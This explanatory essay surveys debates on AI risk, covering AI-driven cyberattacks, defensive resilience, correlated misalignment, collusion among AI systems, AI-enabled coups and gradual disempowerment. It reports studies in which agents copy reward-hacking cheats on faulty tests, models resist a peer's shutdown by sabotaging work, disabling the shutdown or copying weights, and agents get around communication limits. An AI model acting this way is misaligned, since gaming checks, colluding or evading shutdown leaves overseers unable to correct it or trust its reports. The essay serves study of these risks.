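In early November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that cyber incidents could soon rise to unprecedented levels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne also said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited.

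Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were combining hacking software meant for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses.

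Japan saw a sharper rise. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The rate rose from at most 7 a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase AI caused, and one attack on a shared supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers.

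These attackers mostly didn't have better AI than the defenders. The NCSC describes them as using cheap open models, while Glasswing's partners had one of the best models in the world. The attackers succeeded because their victims weren't Glasswing's partners or had neglected basic precautions. This supports Kapoor's call to help schools and hospitals, but it also shows that a society can have excellent defensive AI without using it where attackers strike.

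Attackers may soon be able to find new weaknesses too. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute has built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Installing patches quickly will help only once a patch exists, and in May maintainers were taking two weeks to write one for a serious flaw.

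### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that this dangerous period will end with defenders far ahead. He expects developers to run bug-finding AI on all their code before releasing it, and to check the most important parts with mathematical proof. Some flaws would survive, because people find it hard to say exactly what they want a program to do and won't pay for perfect security in a video game. But he expects flaws to be rare in the systems that keep people alive.

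Buterin mainly criticises the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*. In 2030, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases and then triggers them with a chemical spray. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He says that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-best should be able to put air filters in buildings.

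Buterin gives rough figures for what such measures could do. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that tell people at once that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these cut it by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. If the three measures together cut transmission by a factor of 18, each case would cause about 0.8 new cases, and the outbreak would die out because that number is below one. This result depends on all three measures working everywhere. In a city with cleaner air alone, each case would still cause nearly four more.

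Buterin argues that a good chance of partly failing could deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, though he doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily. His plan works only if the AI doesn't control every local police force and security system, can't hack them all at once, and doesn't control public debate so completely that nobody wants to prepare. To protect public debate, he suggests giving people AI that runs on their own devices and warns them about manipulation.

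Buterin calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves, which he thinks would require one dominant power watching everybody. A powerful AI could take over that surveillance system and use it against people. He still supports slowing the development of superintelligence, because that would give defenders more time.

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, accepts in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that a friendly AI of similar ability could prepare defences against any particular attack. But he thinks the friendly AI would lose if it were six months behind. He also points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't practical.

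Tom Davidson, another participant, replied that six months might matter little if new factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build. That is a fair point if an AI needs factories to attack, but it is much less reassuring if the AI needs only a laboratory and a pathogen, because the air filters would also take years to install.

Yudkowsky raised a more practical objection to the claim that good AI always stays ahead of bad AI. He asked where the AI was that talks people out of delusions that chatbots encouraged. Developers had the technology to attempt one, but nobody had built it in advance. Glasswing is a partial answer, since Anthropic gave defenders access first. But the project deals with software flaws, which companies already pay people to find, and no similar market exists for putting germicidal lamps in every school.

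### Biology and harms that nobody can undo

Attack may have a bigger advantage in biology than in computing. A software company can send a patch to a billion devices overnight, but health services can't protect a billion people that quickly. Pathogens also copy themselves, so one successful release may be enough. Buterin admits that a full-scale biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his calculations don't cover mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules.

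Defenders' best chance is to stop the attack before the release. Kapoor points out that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills as well as information, and that AI mostly provides information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) supports this with a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the tasks.

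This is better evidence than a written quiz, because people who can explain a laboratory procedure often can't carry it out. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect, and the models it used were more than a year old by late 2026. It also tested beginners, and AI might help trained biologists more because they already have the practical skills that beginners lack. A rogue AI would need human helpers or laboratory robots, and it might choose experts as its helpers.

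The most obvious place to stop an attacker is at the companies that make DNA to order, which can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and refuse any that match. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI can improve this screening by recognising dangerous sequences that simpler software would miss. Kapoor also recommends tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to make hazardous compounds with AI's help, which would reveal gaps in the defences. Progress seems slow, since Kapoor was still recommending better screening in May 2026, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check.

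The case for resilience depends on people being able to recover from failures. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, but software companies learned from them and built better defences. People can't learn from a mistake that kills nearly everyone, and they might not be able to reverse an AI takeover. A defence that works only after a few failures isn't good enough for these harms.

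Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project make a related point about Covid-19. In early March 2020, some people noticed that cases were growing exponentially and expected a pandemic. Others thought this too speculative because nobody had yet proved, for example, that the virus would spread as well in other countries as it had in China. By the time they had proof, it was too late to prepare. Governments can avoid this problem with resilience measures if they pay for them in advance, since air filters, for instance, are useful whether or not an AI attack ever comes. But Kapoor asks for stronger evidence before governments restrict AI itself, and if the harm is irreversible, that evidence might come too late.

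### From human attackers to an AI attacker

The AI Futures Project's strongest objection comes from a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens about Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Mickens says that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad". In his telling, a good password and some care with emails will probably protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, because its agents will replace your phone with a lump of uranium shaped like a phone.

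Alexander and colleagues use the joke to argue that ordinary security relies on three assumptions that a hostile superintelligence would break. These are that people know who some of their friends and enemies are, that their enemies won't spend a state's resources on attacking them in particular, and that hackers can't overthrow the legal system that protects their victims. They agree that Kapoor and Narayanan's methods are useful while AI is near human level. Beyond that level, they think the only good plan is to make sure the AI doesn't want to attack.

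The comparison with Mossad depends on the two sides being so unequal. A private citizen can't stop Mossad, but other governments protect some of their secrets from it because they have their own spies, money and experts. People with AI as capable as the attacker's would be more like one of those governments. The joke therefore describes what happens if people's AI is less capable than the attacker's, as Alexander and colleagues expect.

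The attackers of 2026 were ordinary criminals and spies, so they are an imperfect guide to a rogue AI. A rogue AI could get in through the same flaws and would be kept out by the same patches, so the figures on repair apply to it directly. But it might want something that no criminal does. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals. Most criminals want money, so they choose easy victims and leave enough of the economy intact to keep stealing from it.

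Criminals also ignore most of the weaknesses they could use. VulnCheck has identified 442 published flaws that Anthropic discovered, and attackers are known to have exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws aren't very dangerous. The low number may also mean that criminals have limited time and easier options. In that case, an AI that could run thousands of copies of itself might try all 442.

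A rogue AI would also probably be more capable than the cheap models behind this autumn's attacks. The models that broke into real systems during tests in 2026 came from leading developers, and some were not yet public. But a rogue AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to avoid the repeated, easily noticed attempts that many criminals can risk, and it would have reason to spare the power stations and data centres it ran on.

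## Whether the defenders' AI would be loyal, and who would have it

Anyone who expects the defenders' AI systems to find software flaws before attackers do, or to outnumber a rogue AI, assumes that those systems will be loyal. A misaligned system might do the job badly on purpose or side with the attacker. Even a loyal one might obey only the company or government that controls it, which would be little help to everyone else.

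### Systems that share a fault

Copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy has a hidden goal, they all have it. Models from different companies have different weights, but their developers train them with similar methods on much of the same text. Many systems could therefore be misaligned for the same reason, which is called correlated misalignment.

Suppose people rely on five systems and each has a 10% chance of being disloyal. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five are disloyal is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But if half of each system's risk comes from a single flaw in a training method they all share, the chance is at least 5%, or 1 in 20.

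Nobody has measured how disloyalty is correlated across models, but researchers have measured whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. After allowing for accuracy, having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link, chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Buying from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent systems.

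Forecasting errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with correlation *ρ* between each pair, their average is as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

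independent forecasters. With *ρ* at 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise this above 1.3. With *ρ* at 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1, and a large crowd is worth nearly 5.

These are mistakes about facts, so they are weak evidence about the models' goals. But shared mistakes matter when one AI checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models marked wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, which is also when people have to rely more on AI to check AI.

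### Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin

Buterin's plan for surviving a hostile superintelligence includes AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that in the worse ending of *AI 2027*, nobody ever learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the race, wrongly thinks it has solved alignment. Academics or smaller companies might work out in 2028 how to align an AI of roughly human ability, but by then it would be too late, and OpenBrain's AI might have sabotaged their research.

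In the discussion that followed, Abram Demski pointed out that AI would also have to produce Buterin's other defences. If the best AIs were allied, they could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version of it. Demski didn't think hundreds of AI companies would necessarily help, because they would all train their models in similar ways.

Tom Davidson thought people might catch this kind of sabotage. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo expected the evidence to be too ambiguous for anyone to act on. Some employees would decide that the AI was hostile, but others would think it was behaving reasonably and merely had different priorities. He accepted that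 this would change if the whole company distrusted its AI.

Davidson's test also depends on human experts being good enough to think of ideas the AI should have had. It would be useful for testing an AI of about human ability, but much less useful for one far more capable than humans.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose how their scenario ends, so the ending isn't evidence that alignment will fail. But in his reply, Kokotajlo does point out that Buterin's plan needs someone to succeed at alignment before the attack. This is also awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan, who would rather not rely on alignment for safety, because people with AI can match a rogue AI only if their own AI is aligned well enough to fight it.

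### Inspecting systems and keeping them apart

Kapoor and Narayanan see deception as an engineering problem and would look for it inside the model. Looking there is more valuable when faults are correlated across models, because a developer who finds a fault in one model knows what to look for in the others. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to help with the detection, which is less reassuring if that AI has the same fault.

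Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 and again in 2022 that people could safely get answers from very capable AI systems they didn't trust, as long as the systems couldn't collude. Some systems would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, specialised systems would carry it out, and other systems would monitor the work. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates the argument and lists what makes collusion easier or harder.

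| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing tasks |
| They can communicate freely | They can communicate only through limited channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
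| They all understand the situation | They lack the knowledge they would need to coordinate |

Drexler points out that developers already have practical reasons to prefer the conditions on the right. For example, competing systems produce better answers, and varied critics find more mistakes.

Having more AI systems makes a plot among them harder to keep secret only if the systems can make different choices. Suppose a plot fails if any system reports it, and each system has a 5% chance of doing so. With 20 independent systems, the plot stays secret with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100, the probability is about 0.6%. But if the systems are copies that always make the same choice, the plot stays secret 95% of the time, however many copies there are.

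In the discussion of Buterin's reply, Lukas Finnveden said he expected several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another participant suggested that one such AI might do better by siding with people in return for, say, 80% of all future resources than by sharing with the other AIs. A third objected that people couldn't check whether the AI would keep its promise, or trust any tool it gave them for checking. Finnveden also doubted that people would credibly offer so much.

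If that is right, bargaining with superintelligences won't protect people, who would have to prevent collusion by limiting what the systems know and whom they can contact. Drexler's proposal does this for systems that answer questions, but doing it for agents that share files and work together for days is much harder. OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to get around restrictions on communication. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will soon interact much more, perhaps more than people interact with one another or with AI. Companies that deploy agents this way will often create the conditions on the left of the table.

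### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without coordinating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About four fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and five other commercial models were used in some of the experiments. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

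Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that passed the test, usually by returning the wrong answer that the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether the system had accepted it.

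| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| On a new problem, after an empty record on the last one | 32% |
| On a new problem, after an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
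| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |

In the first round of one experiment, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In the large networks, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to raise the overall cheating rate from 11% to 30% over three more rounds.

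Honest agents could stop much of this if they spoke up early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents copied a teammate's cheat when nobody objected. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Copying a cheat falls far short of conspiring, which involves sharing an aim, dividing up the work and hiding it from outsiders. Vaid's agents each worked on their own problem and left the evidence in a record. They seem to have treated the "accepted" label as permission and the teammate's code as a method. The cheater's message recommending the cheat had no effect, so the agents weren't effectively recruiting one another. The habit also faded quickly. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% without the bad example, and none of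 the 3,055 agents that tried a second problem in the networks cheated on it.

Vaid also examined a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. The probe's scale ran from 0 for a model working alone to 1 for a model with explicit permission to cheat. The model scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so the label may have made no difference. Kapoor and Narayanan have this sort of inspection in mind, but Vaid knew exactly what to look for, unlike a developer searching for an unknown hidden goal.

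For defenders, the most worrying result is that a model that behaved well alone behaved badly alongside other agents. A developer who tests each agent separately would miss this. A rogue AI might not need to persuade the defenders' agents if it could leave a bad example in files they share. However, Vaid tested only programming problems with one faulty test.

The results also support Drexler's case for variety. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A team that included it would have had at least one member likely to report the problem. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so buyers can't assume that one company's models will always resist copying them.

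### Models that favour or protect other models

Several studies have found that language models prefer text written by language models. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), models chose between goods described by people or by AI, and preferred the AI's descriptions. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models prefer résumés that resemble their own writing. An early abstract of that paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), put the bias towards a model's own résumés at 68% to 88% when the content was of equal quality.

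This matters to job applicants, but it is only weak evidence of disloyalty, since a model may favor a familiar style regardless of who wrote the text.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* is much more relevant to whether the defenders' AI would be loyal. All eight models in the study acted to protect another model from shutdown without being asked. The researchers had only told them about their past dealings with it. Some models put deliberate errors in their work, some disabled the shutdown process or pretended to comply, and some copied the other model's weights elsewhere. Rates of such behaviour reached 99% in some conditions. Models protected cooperative peers more often, but they also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

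An AI told to shut down a rogue AI would be in almost the same position. Protecting another model is closer to collusion than copying its code is, because it means working against the user for the other model's benefit. The model had no agreement with the one it was protecting, though, so this wasn't a conspiracy.

The tests were simulations and may not have been realistic. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a scenario set at a fictional company called OpenBrain, the same name used in *AI 2027*. A model that recognised the name might have been playing the part of a rebellious AI.

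The researchers don't know why the models did it. Fortune (2026) reports that their suggestions include habits learned from human writing, a general reluctance to harm other agents, and "something resembling AI solidarity". The reason matters because a model that is reluctant to harm anyone might also refuse to help a rogue AI attack people, but it would be dangerous to defend a country with one that felt solidarity with other AIs.

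### How far the public is behind

Even loyal AI protects only the people who can use it. Developers keep some models to themselves, sell access to others, and sometimes publish a model's weights. In May 2026, Kapoor estimated that the models available to the public were "at most a few months" behind the frontier, counting commercial and open-weight models together. He also thought that rival states could match the frontier within months. Both estimates are informed guesses rather than measurements.

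In a crisis, anyone using a commercial model depends on its developer, which can change the model or cut off access. A rogue AI that controlled the developer's servers could do the same. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid this risk, but they still need the computers, and their model may be weaker.

The developer also decides who gets new abilities first. Project Glasswing gave defenders a sensible head start, but one company, Anthropic, decided who counted as a defender.

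A lead of a few months may be enough to decide a conflict. Kokotajlo thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI, but he expects that the extra work of aligning an AI would put a company more than three months behind. If he is right, the companies with the most trustworthy AI will tend not to have the most powerful AI. If alignment makes AI more useful, as Drexler believes, careful companies may fall less far behind.

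### When "humanity" means one company or government

People who lead a coup normally need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and both can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without this support. They describe three ways:

- Political or military leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
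- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces or government later use. The systems would pass their tests and obey their real master when the time came.
- A few insiders could keep for themselves AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

An AI that helps its owner carry out a coup is aligned rather than rogue, since it does what its owner intends. Even if "humans with AI" defeated every rogue system, as the balance argument predicts, most humans could still lose all their power to the winners.

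A coup could also make an AI takeover easier. The plotters would have to give their AI a lot of power quickly, and they couldn't ask many people to help check it without risking exposure. If the AI had goals of its own, it might seize power from them.

No government has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with AI, so this danger is mostly in the future. But people are already arguing over who controls AI. Kapoor worries about government control over which AI products people can share and use, and gives the example of the US government designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

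### Remedies that work against each other

Kapoor and Narayanan say there is an "inescapable" tension between defending against a superintelligence and defending against people who use AI to dominate others. The first would mean concentrating power and controlling AI centrally, while the second means spreading power, often by making AI more widely available. Most remedies for disloyal AI involve the same tension.

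| Remedy | Danger it reduces | Danger it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Let only a few organisations have powerful AI | Criminals misusing AI, or careless developers losing control of it | A coup by one of those organisations |
| Release model weights to everyone | A monopoly on powerful AI | Attacks with AI that nobody can recall |
| Make AI obey its owner | Rogue AI | A coup by the owner |
| Train AI to refuse illegitimate orders | A coup by the owner | AI that wrongly refuses correction |
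| Use many independent models | One fault disabling every defence | At least one model going rogue |

Restricting access to AI can also make rogue AI more dangerous. If most software relies on the same few models, one weakness affects all of it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Kapoor and Narayanan add that only researchers inside a few companies would have the deep access needed to study the models' safety. The companies might also give their AI more personal data and authority so that it could judge which requests were dangerous, which would increase its power.

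Using several different models instead of one makes it less likely that all of them are disloyal, but more likely that at least one is. If five systems each have an independent 10% chance of being disloyal, there is almost no chance that all five are, but a 41% chance that at least one is. Using several models is therefore safer if the loyal systems can contain a disloyal one, but more dangerous if one disloyal system can do irreversible harm.

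Kapoor and Narayanan accept that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend promoting them cautiously for now, while being ready to change course. Changing course would work for a subsidy or a regulation, but not for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the best AI available to many parties, within and between countries, and spreading data centres across democracies. Developers could provide this access without releasing weights, so they could still detect misuse and withdraw a dangerous model. But someone would have to stop them from cutting off their rivals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend auditing AI for secret loyalties and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers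 would give less protection if their models had the same faults.

Kokotajlo and Davidson both worry about a single dominant AI project. Davidson thinks even if only one company solved alignment, its AI might protect everyone, which is a reason not to merge the companies. Kokotajlo thinks the most powerful AI has to be aligned, and wants countries to govern its development together. He compares this to the UN Security Council, which no single country controls. Another participant pointed out that any of the council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. A veto could keep one government from turning shared AI against the others, but it could also delay the response to a rogue AI.

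## How people could lose power without any rogue AI

Independent suppliers, outside audits and a veto over a shared AI project could help against an AI or a person that tries to seize power, but they would help much less if nobody was trying to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could hand over their power in small steps, each of which seemed sensible to whoever took it. Eventually people would be unable to influence the economy, culture and governments they depend on, even though no AI had rebelled. A machine-learning conference published a version later that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

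### Why economies, cultures and states serve people

Kulveit and colleagues first observe that the large systems people live in serve them fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought. The importance of this reliance on people is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it.

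Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, less of the economy's income goes to people, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Earlier machines also replaced workers, but only in particular jobs, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could compete for the new jobs too.

Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. A belief that badly harms its followers tends to lose them, which limits how far it can spread. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat much of what people read, ideas could spread even if they benefit nobody. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", warned in an interview with Rob Wiblin that culture might start to replicate independently of people and drift in directions that are bad for them.

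States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats people badly enough risks strikes, unpaid taxes and police who won't fire on a crowd. These would be less of a threat to an automated state.

Some incentives already work against people, as when a company earns more by making an app hard to put down. AI may act on such incentives more effectively than human staff, who sometimes have scruples. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people might end up unable to get enough resources even to survive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

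That last step is the least certain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over civilisation's direction. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long once AI controlled most real resources.

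### How one loss could speed up another

The three systems depend on one another. People who do badly in the economy can ask the state for help, and people with a bad government can use their money or the press to oppose it. If they lose influence in one system, they are less able to defend their influence in the others.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *L* be the share of their original influence that people have lost. Each year they lose a further amount *a* as AI takes over more work. They also lose *bL*, because earlier losses make new ones easier, and win back *rL* by resisting. The change each year is

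*a* + (*b* − *r*)*L*.

Suppose *a* is 2 percentage points. If *b* and *r* are both zero, people lose everything in 50 years. If *b* is 0.1 and nobody resists, it takes about 19 years. If *b* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.15, the loss levels off at 40%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But in the model, slow losses can become fast ones unless resistance is stronger than the feedback between systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect *r* to shrink as *L* grows, because people resist mainly by withholding work, money and obedience, which would matter less and less.

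### A state that no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers

Suppose a state gets most of its revenue from people who work. AI companies then grow until they pay nearly all of its taxes. The state is considering a school programme that would cost 10 units a year and raise the taxes workers pay by a fifth.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from workers | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from companies | 20 | 380 |
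| Share of revenue lost if workers stop paying | 80% | 5% |
| Extra revenue from the school programme | 16 | 4 |

The state is now four times as rich and could easily afford the schools. But the programme used to pay for itself, and now it loses 6 units a year. A general strike, which would once have ruined the state, would now be a nuisance. If machines do the work of soldiers and police, the state also doesn't have to worry that its forces will side with the strikers.

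In this example, the government has lost one reason to look after people, so more depends on kindness and elections. It may still look after them because its leaders care about children or need parents' votes.

Countries that live on oil offer the closest real comparison. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to support the argument and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens. The two monarchies better support a milder claim, that people can live comfortably under a state that doesn't need their taxes while having little say in how it governs. Norway also has oil and is a stable democracy, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. If the comparison holds, a country's institutions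 when AI arrives could matter a great deal.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine build *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) around the comparison with oil. They argue that once AI can do people's work, powerful people and institutions will lose their incentive to invest in everyone else. They expect companies to automate junior jobs first and work upwards. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that even the powerful could lose control, because competition would push them to leave their decisions to AI too. Drago and Laine worry mainly that a few people will no longer need the rest, so they put more hope in spreading AI widely, which would keep ordinary people economically useful and preserve their bargaining power. This helps only while a person with AI produces more than the AI alone.

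### Delegation as the danger

Kulveit and colleagues could accept nearly all of Kapoor and Narayanan's premises, including that people give AI more access as it proves reliable. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as a reason to expect people to stay in charge, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people lose their power through this same increase in access.

Trials on minor tasks would screen out a robot that steals paperclips, but they wouldn't stop a tax office from giving more work to an AI that had run it well for five years. The office would have good reason to do so, as would every other office with an AI that good. Least privilege wouldn't prevent this either, because it limits a system to the access its tasks require, and that access would grow as the tasks did.

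The argument would also apply to a careful society that tested every system properly, because acts of delegation that are safe individually may be unsafe together.

### Whether loyal AI would warn people in time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected under the paper's post on the LessWrong forum that if developers solve alignment, anyone can have an AI adviser that wants what its user wants. People could ask their advisers whether they were losing power and what to do about it. Greenblatt expects shareholders, board members and governments to watch closely for changes that would disempower them, and to reject those changes out of self-interest, without having to coordinate with anyone. One of the paper's authors confirmed that they disagree, and don't think even fully aligned personal representatives would necessarily be enough.

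Others in the discussion explained how good AI advisers might fail. One pointed out that people can have conflicting wishes, as when someone wants to keep control of their future but also to avoid causing trouble or questioning a cherished belief. An AI that respects those wishes is obedient, even if its user ends up worse off. Developers could build an AI that tries to make its users wiser, but then it would be steering them. Another participant imagined an adviser that tells its user to press for massive government reform, then explains that it can't help because the government supervises it.

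These limits are real, but they apply mostly to people who don't want advice or whose advisers someone else controls. Greenblatt accepts that many people may be deluded or shut out, but the objection requires only that some people listen and keep their power.

### Competition that leaves no time for people

A defender of the paper answered Greenblatt with a model of two groups, A and B, each made up of people and AI. Every week the more powerful group survives. The people in A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while those in B add the condition that people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive but its people would lose power. Human meetings take hours or weeks, and if an AI could simulate one in seconds, an organisation that waited for the real meeting would lose.

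Greenblatt questioned why the winner should take everything, and argued that B could do nearly as well as A anyway. B's AI can gather power in exactly the same way and defer to people only about how to use it in the end. It also has to keep the people alive, but Greenblatt puts the present cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of world output. This is the strategy-stealing assumption with A, a careless human group, in place of the rogue AI.

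Greenblatt also considered what would happen if alignment was still unsolved. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead. B then spends an extra month on safety, which has a 50% chance of working. B stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, which has a probability of 2/6, so it wins with aligned AI in

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

of cases. Its chance would have been one half without the delay. Greenblatt regards this as a serious loss but calls it a failure of alignment rather than gradual disempowerment.

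The two sides disagree mainly about whether keeping people in charge reduces power once or repeatedly. Suppose A and B start out equally powerful, but only B keeps people in charge. If this takes away a tenth of B's power once, B will always be about 90% as powerful as A. If it takes away 1% every week, B will be 59% as powerful after a year and 7% after five years. An AI that consults people only about final goals would lose little power by doing so. People who want to understand and approve what their organisations do along the way will lose some power every week, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to keep this sort of control.

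Another participant gave a more ordinary example, in which one company employs a person for $5,000 a month and five AI workers for another $5,000. Its rival spends the same $10,000 on ten AI workers. If each worker produces the same amount, the rival produces two thirds more and can undercut the first company until it closes. Greenblatt didn't dispute that people might lose their jobs quickly. Greenblatt claimed only that some people could stay in control and cheaply support the others, and added that the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring.

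That concession matters because if a few owners keep all the power, most people have lost control, even if humanity as a whole has not in the sense Kulveit and colleagues mean. The outcome would resemble that of the coups Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, but nobody would have to plan it.

### When everyone gains from delegating and everyone loses

People with perfect advice can still make choices that leave them all worse off. Suppose that each of 100 organisations gains 3 units by delegating a decision to AI, but each delegation makes people's cooperation less necessary and so leaves all 100 organisations 0.05 units worse off. An organisation's own choice to delegate gains it 3 units and loses it only 0.05, so its adviser will correctly recommend delegating. If all 100 delegate, each gains 3 units but loses 5, a net loss of 2.

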